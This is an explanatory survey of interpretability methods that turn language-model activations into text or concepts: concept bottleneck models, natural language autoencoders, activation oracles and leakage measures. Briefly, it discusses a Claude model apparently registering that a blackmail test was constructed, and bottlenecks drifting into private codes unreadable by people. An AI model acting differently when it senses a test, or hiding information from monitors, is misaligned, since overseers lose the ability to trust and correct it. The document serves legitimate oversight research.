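# Testing the faithfulness of natural language bottlenecks that explain model activations

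## What a natural language bottleneck is and what it means for one to be faithful

A natural language bottleneck is a stage in an AI system where information can pass only as named concepts or readable text. Researchers build these stages because a neural network's internal state consists of numbers that nobody can read directly. If the information that matters has to pass through a short list of concepts or a paragraph of English, a person can read it and learn something about what the network represents. But the text can leave out most of the state, repeat the input, or contain false claims, and still score well on the test the bottleneck's builders chose. An explanation is faithful, roughly, when it correctly describes the model behind it. Researchers use the word in several senses, though, and the differences matter to anyone deciding whether to trust an explanation.

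### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates new tokens one at a time. It has a stack of layers, each of which updates a long vector of numbers at every token position, partly by processing each position separately and partly by moving information between positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. A model with 60 layers that reads 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 activations, so an explanation of one activation covers a very small part of the model's computation.

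Several tools for working with activations don't produce sentences. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to read one property from activations, such as whether the text is in French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into a few active directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are unnamed. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a person or another model usually looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and notes what they have in common. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) obtained one such vector by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating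 that the model was being tested.

### A bottleneck inside the prediction and a bottleneck attached afterwards

In some systems, the prediction itself is computed from the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and named such a system a concept bottleneck model (CBM). One function, g, maps the input x to scores for a fixed set of concepts, and another, f, maps those scores to the label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input affects the prediction only through the concept scores. In their medical task, x is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label is a four-level grade of arthritis severity. They also built CBMs that sort bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

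The practical advantage is that a person can correct the concept scores. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the bone spur score, and f computes a new grade from the corrected value. The same edit would not change the label in a model that predicts concepts alongside it, because there the label does not depend on the concept scores. Koh and colleagues note that the edit shows how the model's prediction depends on its own concept score, not what causes arthritis in a knee. The constraint need not reduce accuracy much. Their best CBMs did slightly better than an unconstrained network on the x-rays and misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% without the constraint.

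Activation explainers describe the activations of an existing model, called the target model. A verbalizer, itself a language model, takes one of these activations and writes a text about it. Some explainers consist only of a verbalizer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds a reconstructor, which predicts the original activation from the text, and the two are trained together to make that prediction accurate. The text is a bottleneck between the verbalizer and the reconstructor because it is the reconstructor's only input. The target model is frozen and its own computation doesn't pass through the text, so removing the NLA would leave all of its predictions unchanged.

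So "the explanation accounts for the prediction" means different things for a CBM and an activation explainer. With a CBM it is true by construction, because anyone who has the concept scores and f can compute the label without seeing the x-ray. But the score labelled "bone spur" may not measure bone spurs, or may measure other things as well. With an activation explainer, a good reconstruction shows that the text accounts for much of the activation, in the sense that a second network can rebuild the vector from it. The reconstruction provides no evidence about whether the target model acted on the things the text mentions. Testing that requires changing the target model's state and observing the output.

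A trained model also may not contain the concepts a person wants to read from it. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier, and the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with roughly 3% for their CBMs, which were trained to predict the attributes.

### Five questions inside one word

This literature usually contrasts faithfulness with plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. The generator will produce convincing text, but nothing in its training ties that text to the reasoning of the model it is supposed to explain.

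Later authors narrow the word in different directions. For Šekrst and Geld an explanation is faithful when the role it attributes to a state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the word to single claims within an explanation, and expressly not to whether the explanation describes the model's downstream computation. An explanation could therefore count as faithful in one paper and fail in the other without any disagreement about the facts. It is safer to drop the single word and ask five things separately:

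1. Does the plain meaning of the concepts or words carry the information?
2. How much does the text leave out?
3. Does the content come from the activation, or from the input text or the explainer's own knowledge?
4. Are the claims true?
5. Does the target model use what the text describes?

Even in a CBM, where everything passes through the concepts, a concept can carry information beyond its plain meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers. In training, the model can learn to store evidence of spread in the exact value of the tumour-grade score. The recommendation improves, but a clinician who reads the score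 as tumour grade does not know that it also contains evidence of spread, and a clinician who corrects the score changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Information that passes through the bottleneck without being part of the plain meaning of its concepts or words is called leakage. In an NLA, the corresponding worry is that the reconstructor has learned to rely on a private code, which is wording whose stated content is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

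A text is complete to the extent that it leaves nothing out. This can be measured by how much of the activation the text accounts for, or by how much of the activation's effect on the output it accounts for. The two measures can disagree because a small component of the vector may drive the output, and a reconstruction from the text could match nearly all of the vector but miss that component.

An explanation can be entirely correct even if its content did not come from the activation it is meant to explain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for instance by prompting. Their example is a question about which country a person called Alice comes from. A verbalizer might find the country in the target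 model's activation, or it might find only the name Alice and supply the country from its own memory. The explanation could be the same in both cases, but in the second it would reveal nothing about the target model's knowledge. Probes and SAEs carry less of this risk, since simple linear operations presumably have little capacity to add information. A verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could infer things that the activation does not encode.

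An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. A claim may therefore be true of the activation and drawn from it, yet explain nothing about the model's behaviour.

### Three kinds of claim

The difficulty of checking a claim depends on what the claim is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the input, claims whose truth is determined by the hidden state, and claims about the whole process by which the model produces its output, including what it plans or intends.

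The claim "The user asks about trademark compliance" is about the input, so anyone with the transcript can check it. Verbalizers sometimes get such claims wrong. Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it. Researchers call this confabulation, meaning that the source text contradicts the claim or doesn't support it.

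A claim about what an activation holds differs from a claim about the text, even when the wording is the same. Denamganaï says that an activation settles a claim when the claim is true of every run of the model that could have produced that activation. By this standard, a claim can be right about the transcript and wrong about the activation. For example, a long contract may give a date in its opening line, while an activation taken near the end may contain no information about it. An explanation that mentions the date would pass a check against the text even though the verbalizer could only have guessed it, because that check doesn't test whether the activation holds the date.

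Claims about what the model is doing are the ones people most want from these tools, but they are also the hardest to verify. In a simulated test of whether a Claude model would resort to blackmail, an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though the model had written nothing like that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot compare this with the model's actual belief, which nobody can observe. They rely instead on indirect evidence that the NLA measure rises and falls when they change conditions that ought to affect it. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which merely registered artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would rise and fall in the same way. Their objection seems right. The experiments support the claim that the activations hold something correlated with being in a test, but they don't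 establish that it is a belief.

So only claims about the input can be checked directly. Checking the other two kinds requires an experiment on the model or a case where researchers planted the answer themselves.

### An illustration: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that the model uses an intermediate step through Texas, alongside a more direct shortcut. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the features that represent Texas and activated features for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This makes the Texas step one of the best-supported claims about the inside of a language model. The features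 belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the model, which is a reason for some caution, but the model itself produced the answer "Sacramento".

Suppose a verbalizer reads an activation from this prompt at a point where the model has already inferred Texas. The three explanations below are invented for illustration, though the second borrows a phrase from Šekrst and Geld, who use the same case.

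- "The state containing Dallas is Texas, and the model is using Texas to find the capital."
- "This has to do with the Lone Star State."
- "The passage is a quiz question about Houston, Texas."

The explanation that goes from Dallas through Texas to the capital is true, and the California swap is evidence that it describes a state the model uses. It leaves out the shortcut, though, so even a good explanation is only partly complete. It is also unclear whether the verbalizer read "Texas" from the activation or inferred it. The verbalizer never sees the prompt, but the activation may well retain the word "Dallas", and any competent language model can get from Dallas to Texas unaided. One test would be to run the verbalizer again on the activation after the swap. If the explanation still named Texas, that would suggest the verbalizer had been inferring it from "Dallas".

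The Lone Star explanation is true but incomplete. A reader who had only that sentence would know which US state was active, but not that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step to identify a capital.

The Houston explanation is wrong, since the prompt never mentions Houston. But it contains Texas, a large Texan city and a geography question, which could easily be enough to tell this activation apart from thousands of others. A reconstructor might return a vector close to the original, and the explanation would then score well. Šekrst and Geld's case against NLAs rests on this difference between identifying a state and describing it. The Houston mistake is easy to catch by comparing the explanation with the prompt. An explanation that read "the model is recalling a memorised sentence about Dallas and Austin" would be just as close in theme, but reading the prompt could not refute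 it. Given the shortcut, it might even be partly true, and showing that it omits the step through Texas would take an experiment like the California swap.

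## How activations are turned into text and back

Nobody has the correct English description of an activation, so an NLA's verbalizer has no right answers to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead score each explanation on how closely the reconstructor's vector matches the original activation, so a false explanation such as the Houston one can still score well.

### One activation, from vector to text to vector

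The input is a single activation h from layer l of the target model. In the NLAs for three Claude models, l is two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers first rescale h to length one, so the later steps use only its direction.

The verbalizer starts as a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that describes it as a "meticulous AI researcher" and requests an explanation made up of four or five short snippets. The prompt contains one special token. A language model normally converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. Here the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the special token's embedding. In the open-model NLAs, the constant is large, well above the usual size of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that this lets the vector pass through the early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers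 that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, z, by sampling one token at a time, so two runs on the same activation will usually give different texts.

The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but it keeps only the first l layers. Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page lists 71 billion parameters for the verbalizer and 47 billion for the reconstructor for Llama-3.3-70B at layer 53. The reconstructor reads z inside a second fixed prompt, which presents z as a text to summarise, and produces its own layer-l activation at the last token.

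A learned affine map then turns that vector into the reconstruction, ĥ, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. The map is needed because, as Šekrst and Geld explain, the vector is the state of a model that has just read an explanation, whereas h is the state of a model partway through the original document, and the two kinds of state lie in different regions of the same space.

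### The loss and the score

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, taken over many activations and many sampled explanations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This number is hard to read alone, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the error of a system that ignores the explanation and always returns the mean. If that system had an average error of 0.50 and the NLA had 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the reconstructions were no more accurate than the mean, and a negative score means they were less accurate.

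### The warm start

Starting both networks as copies of the target model made training unstable. The verbalizer had never been given a layer-l activation in place of a word embedding, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut snippets of ordinary text at random points, record the activation at the final token of each, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text up to that token. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary.

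Opus writes summaries only in a loose sense. It is told that a language model has to predict what comes after the snippet, and is asked for the four or five features most important for that prediction. It should focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends, and the last feature has to describe the very end of the snippet. One snippet about Korean court politics in 1519 broke off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing, that the text was in the style of a formal chronicle, and that the story was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting.

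Opus guesses what a model would make of the snippet without seeing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this brings unknown biases into the bottleneck. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, since documents have no assistant persona for Opus to speculate about, but they did not study the biases carefully.

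The verbalizer learns to describe what a model expects or keeps track of from Opus's guesses, before reconstruction training starts. Such phrasing in a finished explanation is therefore weak evidence that the activation itself contains an expectation. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, also remains after the rest of training.

After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

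### Training for reconstruction

The main training stage uses no supplied summaries. The Claude NLAs train on activations from a corpus that is about 95% ordinary documents and about 5% transcripts from earlier Claude models. At each step, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, the reconstructor turns the explanations back into vectors, and both networks are updated.

Each update to the reconstructor is a step of ordinary regression from the explanation to the true activation. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error.

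The verbalizer can't learn in the same way, because it affects the loss only through its word probabilities, and the error signal can't flow backwards through a choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as the reward. For the open models they use GRPO, an algorithm in which the verbalizer writes several candidate explanations of the same activation and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A small replication on Qwen2.5-7B, described in *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, used four candidates per activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used eight for its baseline NLA, which reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and trains for 500 iterations.

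The reconstructor serves as a fixed scorer for the verbalizer within each training step, but the two networks adapt to each other over a whole run, so a private code could develop between them.

FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The Claude NLAs finish between 0.6 and 0.8. The released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, with its partner, reaches 0.752 on its own mix of chats and web pages, according to Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, excluding the warm start.

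### What holds the text in English

In the formulas above, the words of the explanation affect the loss only through the vector that the reconstructor makes from them, so any text that produces the same vector gets the same reward.

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also pass the reward through a logarithm. When they removed the logarithm in informal tests, training slowed, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. So two NLAs with the same FVE can differ a good deal in how readable their text is.

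Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could also satisfy the objective by repeating verbatim the context that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find explanations that quote whole sentences from the input, but argue that complete copying is impossible because explanations run to fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer contexts. That argument applies only to long documents, since a prompt as short as the one about Dallas would fit into an explanation many times over.

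Two parts of the recipe push against these outcomes. The warm start hands reinforcement learning a verbalizer that already writes coherent paragraphs. A penalty then discourages it from drifting away. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, the comparison is between the verbalizer's current predictions for the next token and the predictions it made just after the warm start. In effect, training maximises

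reward − β × KL(verbalizer now, verbalizer after the warm start)

where β sets the cost of drifting.

A large enough gain in reconstruction can still outweigh that penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably make an NLA write in an unreadable code, although they have not seen this happen with the warm start.

The penalty offers much less protection against falsehood. Suppose the input concerns the Joseon court, but the verbalizer writes that it concerns the court of Goryeo, an earlier Korean dynasty. The true and false descriptions are both fluent and match the style of Opus's summaries. If the warm-started verbalizer assigned them about equal probability, the penalty would barely distinguish between them, and the choice would depend on which one the reconstructor handled better. Training pushes the reconstructor to handle true claims well only to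 the extent that they predict the activation better than false claims on the same theme.

### Chalnev's version and the 2023 proposal

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the proposal and Roger's advice in their acknowledgements. While preparing their paper, they learned that another researcher had arrived at nearly the same method.

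That researcher's report, Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, describes a verbalizer and a reconstructor for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The name comes from translation: going from one language to another and back should return roughly the original sentence. The recipe has the same two stages, with some differences that matter for the text:

- The warm-up uses about 50,000 examples of questions about activations and of predicting nearby tokens. No other model writes summaries.
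- The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.
- The KL penalty compares the verbalizer with the untouched Qwen3-8B, which sees neither the activation nor the verbalizer's prompt. It therefore favours text that an ordinary language model would find natural, and ties the verbalizer to no particular style of explanation.
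- The text is limited to 128 tokens.

Reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That figure can't be compared directly with an FVE of 0.8, because whatever all activations have in common raises cosine similarity, while FVE subtracts it.

The objective allows descriptions that get details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description at one token has a Sarah giving away marbles, which preserves the structure of the situation but gets the people and objects wrong. Yet when Chalnev encoded 1,000 descriptions, the nearest original activation was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, and says it doesn't show that the descriptions are good. The result may be partly because the reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Any text that puts it into a similar state is enough,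 and a passage resembling the original input can easily do that.

### Explainers that need no training

The simplest way to get words out of an activation is to put it into a language model and read what the model writes. *Patchscopes* (2024) gives a general scheme for this. A researcher copies an activation from a chosen source (a prompt, token position, model and layer) and inserts it at a chosen position and layer while a model processes a different prompt. The output depends on this second prompt, which might ask the model to describe whatever is at the inserted position or to continue a sentence. The scheme also covers older tools such as the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into a list of likely next tokens. *SelfIE* (2024) likewise relies on a model's existing ability to put its own internal vectors into words.

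These methods take little compute, and since nobody trains the model to describe activations, it can't learn false habits from training data for that task. But activations from a middle layer are unfamiliar input for the model, and the results depend heavily on the setup. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports inserting averaged activations from scientific documents into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began by saying that a scientific abstract followed, the model's continuation carried some information about the topic. Even at the best settings, 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

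### Explainers trained to answer questions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents LatentQA as a response to this unfamiliarity. Its developers, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, fine-tune a copy of the target model to read activations. They first give the target model a control prompt that introduces some property, such as an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, and collect activations from the conversation. Another language model writes questions and answers about that property. The fine-tuned copy, or verbalizer, then learns to give those answers from the activations alone.

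The training answers come from the properties researchers planted, and nobody checks that a given activation retains them. When an activation has lost the planted property, the verbalizer learns to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object more broadly that supervised methods need cases with known answers, which are narrow compared with what people want to ask. *Doc2LoRA* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA as a baseline from the released code and checkpoint.

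Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training data in *Activation Oracles*, hoping to get a verbalizer that can answer any question. An Activation Oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA's questions about planted instructions. Others turn seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

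An oracle can take one activation or many. It adds each activation v to its own internal state s at a placeholder token early in the network, after scaling v to match:

new s = s + ‖s‖ × v/‖v‖

Training an oracle takes fairly little compute. The one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 H200 GPU-hours, about a sixth of what reinforcement learning took for the NLA on the much smaller Gemma-3-27B, though the oracle's hardware was slightly newer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task, and proposes using better conversations, taking activations from several layers and injecting them more strongly.

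The main practical difference from an NLA is that the investigator chooses the question. An investigator who wants to know whether the model takes the user to be a doctor can ask an oracle directly, while an NLA explanation may never mention it. But the question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by around 10%. One oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks. Their minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse. Still, they make a good argument that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence. When an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA had described the user as Russian well before the reply. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the user was Russian, and if someone had,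 it could have said yes because the question suggested it.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle reads the whole activation, so its answers give little indication of what it relied on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow stage in between. Their encoder scores each activation against a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which they call concepts, and sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero. A second set of weights turns the surviving scores back into a vector:

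a′ = W₂ · Top16(W₁a + b)

The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives a′ and a question, but not the original activation a. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder to predict text. They split web passages into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle stretch, and the decoder predicts the last stretch from the compressed activations. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as marital status or employment. On held-out attributes, the system eventually matched a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations. The bottleneck reduced performance on harder tasks. In a test of whether the decoder could detect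 that one kind of trick prompt was about to extract dangerous instructions, removing the bottleneck more than tripled its success rate.

The concepts offer a way to check the decoder's answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label referring to legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate process writes the labels. The support looks modest, since the same label also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active for reasons unrelated to law. It was also active in nearly every case, although the decoder mentioned liability in only about half of its answers.

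The labels are also the only natural language in this bottleneck, and they are added afterwards, as the names of SAE directions are. The decoder receives a set of numbers, with up to 16 scores for each token and so up to 256 for a stretch of 16 tokens. In one example, the question was whether the assistant took the user to be male. Huang and colleagues list two relevant concepts, with labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can use such concepts as evidence of gender, but a person who read only the labels would have to infer the connection.

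### The designs compared

The last column of the table covers checks that a user can run on a new explanation, for which nobody has the right answer.

| Design | What passes through the bottleneck | Training signal | Check of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | No bottleneck: the model that writes the text receives the whole activation | None | None |
| LatentQA | No bottleneck: the verbalizer receives the whole activation | Answers about a property planted in the prompt | None |
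| Activation Oracles | No bottleneck: the verbalizer receives one or more whole activations | Planted properties, yes-or-no classification and prediction of nearby tokens | None |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | The 16 highest of 32,768 concept scores for each token | Prediction of the text that follows, then answers about the user | Comparing the answer with the labels of the active concepts |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text of fewer than 500 tokens | Squared reconstruction error with a KL penalty, after a warm start on another model's summaries | Reconstruction error, which measures recovery of the vector and leaves the truth of the text untested |
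| Chalnev's version | Text of up to 128 tokens | Cosine similarity with a KL penalty, after a warm-up on questions and token prediction | Cosine similarity, with the same limit |

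## Measuring leakage through concept scores

Leakage is easier to measure in a concept bottleneck model than in a paragraph of English. Annotators have recorded a true value for each concept, so researchers can compare the information in the model's score with the information in the true value. Any extra information in the score is something that the concept's name doesn't account for. A sentence about an activation has no such reference value, which is one reason much of the quantitative work on leakage is on image classifiers that score concepts such as wing colour.

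### Training the two halves

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a CBM's concept predictor, g, and its label predictor, f.

- **Independent:** g learns from the inputs and the annotators' concept values, f learns from those same true values and the labels, and the two meet only when someone uses the model.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
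- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising λ × (concept error) + (label error). The number λ sets how much the concepts matter, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary classifier.

Independent training doesn't use g's scores to train f, so f can't learn to exploit any information they carry beyond the concepts. Sequential training does use them, so f can learn to exploit that information, although g still learns without the labels. In joint training, the label error also changes g. If a concept score can reduce that error by carrying extra information, training will push it to do so.

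The format of the scores also affects how much information can leak. A soft score is a probability, such as 0.83, and a hard score is that probability rounded to 0 or 1. Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number that the network converts to a probability. A hard score holds at most one bit, while a soft score or a logit can hold much more.

### Predicting odd and even from absent digits

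Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with an experiment that *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and the researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images. The correct answer to both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, so a person who had only those answers would have to guess. Mahinpei's sequentially trained model answered correctly about 69% of the time.

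In their own version of the test, Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. They also ran it with the 3s and 4s, about a fifth of the images, left in. A model that used the concepts only as named would get that fifth right and guess the rest, for an accuracy of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Hard scores gave 59.6%, and soft scores gave 64.2%.

Lockhart and colleagues explain the scores geometrically. To produce a score, g measures how far an input lies along some direction, and inputs that differ in other ways usually differ along that direction too. This explains the scores better than a 9's slight resemblance to a 4 does, because g was trained without 3s and 4s. They show the effect with points on a plane that fall into four clusters. The scores in the table below are illustrative and assume that g applies the standard logistic curve to a cluster's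 height.

| Height of cluster | True concept | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | A | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | no | B | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | A | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | B | 0.88 | 1 |

The true concept gives no information about the label, since each answer goes with A half the time, but the soft score determines the label. In the actual experiment, where the clusters have some spread, soft scores predicted the label 85.6% of the time and hard scores 49.5%. g's training did not reward scores that helped predict the label.

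But rounding also discards some real uncertainty about the concepts. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, one of the two labels goes with inputs whose concept nobody could determine, so a score near 0.5 is good evidence for that label. Soft scores gave 99.7% on this dataset and hard scores only 51.9%. As a compromise, they ran g repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer and averaged the results. This gave 95.2% on the ambiguous data and stayed at chance (50.2%) on the digits with the 3s and 4s removed.

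Sources disagree about whether hard scores leak at all. Lockhart and colleagues hold that rounding prevents leakage completely, and Parisini and colleagues say that hard CBMs have none by definition. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei's work as showing that hard concepts also leak, though less. The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. Parisini and colleagues call a model hard only if its halves were also trained independently, so that f learned from true values and could not exploit g's mistakes. Without independent training, rounded scores can still leak, because a detector's errors may correlate with the label, and a hundred yes-or-no answers can together hold a lot of information even though each holds one bit.

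### Leakage in bits

The entropy of the label, H(y), is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(a; y) is the number of bits by which learning a reduces that uncertainty. Parisini and colleagues use these quantities to define concept-task leakage (CTL) for a single concept, where c is the true value and ĉ is the model's score:

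CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

The maximum is there because a score that is less informative about the label than the true concept is a sign of a poor detector, which is a separate problem from leakage.

Their example of a model that hides evidence of cancer spread inside a tumour-grade score can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have high-grade tumours and the other 50 have low-grade tumours. In the high-grade group, 40 patients need aggressive treatment, compared with 10 in the low-grade group.

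1. Half of all patients need aggressive treatment, so H(y) is 1 bit.
2. Once the true grade is known, the odds are 80 to 20 one way or the other, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. So I(c; y) is 1 − 0.72, or 0.28 bits.
3. The model gives every high-grade patient a score of 0.9. It gives low-grade patients 0.1, except for the 10 who need aggressive treatment because their cancer has spread, and they get 0.3.
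4. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 now settle the treatment completely. Only the 50 patients with 0.9 remain uncertain, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.72, or 0.36 bits, and I(ĉ; y) is 0.64 bits.
5. CTL is (0.64 − 0.28) / 1, or 0.36.

Every score in this example is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model would have perfect accuracy on tumour grade while leaking more than a third of a bit. Trained models can also leak despite high accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs that both got about 99% of concepts and 99% of labels right on a small synthetic task. When they replaced the scores with the true concept values, one model's label accuracy did not fall, while the other's ended 30 percentage points below what the true concepts allow.

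The second measure, inter-concept leakage (ICL), asks whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) / √(H(c₁)H(c₂)))

If grade and size are unrelated yes-or-no concepts, each true of half the patients, the second term is 0. The grade score might take four equally common values, one for each combination of grade and size, while the size score is 0 or 1. The grade score then has an entropy of 2 bits, the size score has 1 bit, and they share 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The grade score no longer measures only grade, but this redundancy can help the model predict the label when the size detector fails, because the grade score also contains the size information.

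Real scores vary continuously, so researchers must estimate these quantities from samples. Both estimates were close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be, but an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was not. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the damage done by substituting true values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

Makonnen and colleagues propose a different quantity, which takes all the concepts together:

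I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The joint measure is the information about the label that the scores add for someone who already has all the true concept values. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and compare their errors. In the cancer example it is again 0.36 bits, but the two measures can differ. If the grade score revealed tumour size, and size was also on the concept list, CTL could count that as leakage about the treatment, while the joint measure would not, because the true size is already given. Two scores might also carry no information about the label separately but determine it together, which only the joint measure would detect. However, the joint measure is hard to estimate reliably. In synthetic tests the estimate usually fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in,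 but a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and found four causes of leakage. One is weak concept supervision (a low λ). Raising λ reduces leakage, but never to zero, and once λ passes about 10 the model may fail to learn the label or start leaking more. Another is a score format that can carry more information than the concept needs. When annotators recorded concepts as yes or no, logits leaked more than probabilities, even under strong supervision.

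The third cause is an incomplete concept list. Removing part of the list lowered the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the remaining true concepts from 100% to 83.6% on the bird photographs. In CBMs trained on shortened lists, leakage tended to make up for this loss, and it rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model compared.

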